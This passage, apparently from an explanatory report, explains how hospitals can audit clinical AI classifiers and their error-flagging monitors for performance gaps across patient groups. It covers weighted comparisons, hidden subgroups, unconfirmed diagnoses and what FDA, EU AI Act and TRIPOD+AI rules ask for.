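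Labels can also hide errors when radiologists and the classifier miss the same disease, so the hospital should have a second reader check a random sample from each group without seeing the classifier's answer or the monitor's flag. Where available, a more accurate test or later follow-up is preferable to a second reading.

### Differences in disease and case mix

*Disaggregated evaluation* means measuring performance separately for each group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups when the groups' diseases or characteristics differ, and that more data will not remove these gaps.

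In the heart disease study, for example, 32% of the scans from Black patients and 20% of those from White patients were positive for the disease, if Liang and colleagues' counts are read so that they match the published precision and recall. The second network was right slightly more often for Black patients, both among scans with the disease (60% against 58%) and among scans without it (95% against 92%). Its overall accuracy was still lower for Black patients because a larger share of their scans were positive, and the network often missed the disease.

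Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison. The hospital chooses a factor that might explain the gap between groups, reweights all its patients to match one group's mix of that factor, and compares the result with that group's actual figure. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 30% of small bleeds and 5% of large ones in both groups. If small bleeds make up 20% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, the error rates are 10% and 20%. Reweighting all patients to B's mix also gives 20%, so bleed size explains the whole gap.

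A gap in error rates harms patients even when bleed size explains it. People in group B receive twice as many wrong predictions, so an audit should report the unweighted figures first. A weighted comparison can also make a poor model look acceptable. If the classifier is bad at small bleeds because its developer collected too few examples of them, reweighting will still attribute the gap to bleed size.

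The factors used to group patients can change an audit's conclusion. In the 133-model study, most differences in false positives between patients with different health insurance were no longer significant once the researchers compared patients of similar age. They recommend reporting results for each hospital separately and, when a group is strongly linked to age, comparing patients within age bands.

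### Groups that nobody named

An audit of named groups can miss a problem that affects only part of a group or cuts across several. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched a chest X-ray classifier's results for subgroups with such problems. Among men with a high body mass index, the classifier was 89% accurate but detected only about 10% (±10 percentage points) of the disease. A classifier can miss most of the disease in a group and still be accurate if few people in that group are sick.

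*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) divides patients into "pockets" without using their demographic group or any model's errors. In each pocket with enough data, it estimates the average difference between predictions and outcomes, and whether this differs between two groups. The intervals around these estimates account for the number of pockets. In one synthetic dataset, the model had no detectable error overall, but the audit found that it underestimated illness in a pocket containing a third of the data and overestimated it elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that pocket, and the model's error still differed between groups within it. A single error figure for Black patients could not have separated these two causes.

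Hospitals can use the same approach with the monitor's confidence in place of predicted risk. Any search for hidden groups will find some by chance, so hospitals should use data from new patients to confirm the groups they find.

### Patients whose diagnosis is never confirmed

Once a monitor is in use, it influences which patients get a reliable diagnosis, because clinicians review the flagged cases but often nobody checks the accepted ones. In group B, Monitor 1 flags 200 of 1,000 predictions, of which 120 are errors, and accepts 800, of which 80 are errors. Suppose the hospital confirms the diagnosis for every flagged patient and for a random 200 of the accepted ones. It will find about 20 accepted errors. Dividing 20 by the 140 errors found gives a missed-error rate of 14%, but the true rate is 80 of 200, or 40%. To give the correct rate, each accepted case in the sample has to count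 four times, because it represents four accepted patients.

Outcomes can also be missing for flagged patients, perhaps because they went to another hospital or never had the follow-up test. If half of B's flagged patients have no confirmed diagnosis, the hospital will know of about 60 caught errors and, assuming it has checked all the accepted cases, 80 missed ones. That gives a missed-error rate of 57%, but the rate would be 33% if the classifier was wrong about every flagged patient without a diagnosis. The hospital should publish this range unless it has good reason to think that outcomes are missing at random. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when selection has biased the data, both simple and weighted group comparisons may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how the selection happened.

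The system must also record the classifier's answer for flagged cases, even if it hides that answer from the clinician, because auditors can't tell whether a flag was right without it.

### What regulators and journals ask for

Official requirements cover subgroup testing of diagnoses more clearly than of confidence scores. In the United States, the main document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a non-binding draft guidance from January 2025. According to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft refers to measures such as sensitivity and AUC, subgroup analyses that test for bias, and studies of repeatability and reproducibility, which help quantify the uncertainty of a device's output. Such studies show whether a device gives the same answer twice, but not whether its confidence score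 misses more errors in one patient group than in another. The FDA later put the final version of the guidance on the "B-list" of its planned guidance.

The EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups of people it is meant for. A monitor's missed-error rate could reasonably count as performance, but the Act does not mention it specifically. The Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act on 29 June 2026, according to datenrecht.ch's *digital omnibus on ai auch im rat verabschiedet* (2026). The obligations for high-risk AI built into products under section A of Annex I now do not apply until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the original Act, that section included medical devices.

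TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, recommends reporting performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. A second-stage monitor that predicts whether a diagnosis is wrong is arguably such a model, so a study of one could follow the checklist by reporting missed-error and false-alarm rates for each group. A confidence score built into a classifier is easier to overlook, because a study can report the classifier's sensitivity by group without testing the score.

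Researchers who develop new monitors do not always run these tests either. Rubi and Katz trained their system partly on hand X-rays and photographs of faces, both of which they describe as demographically unbalanced. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that a selector trained on such data "may abstain at different rates across groups, which we did not audit".
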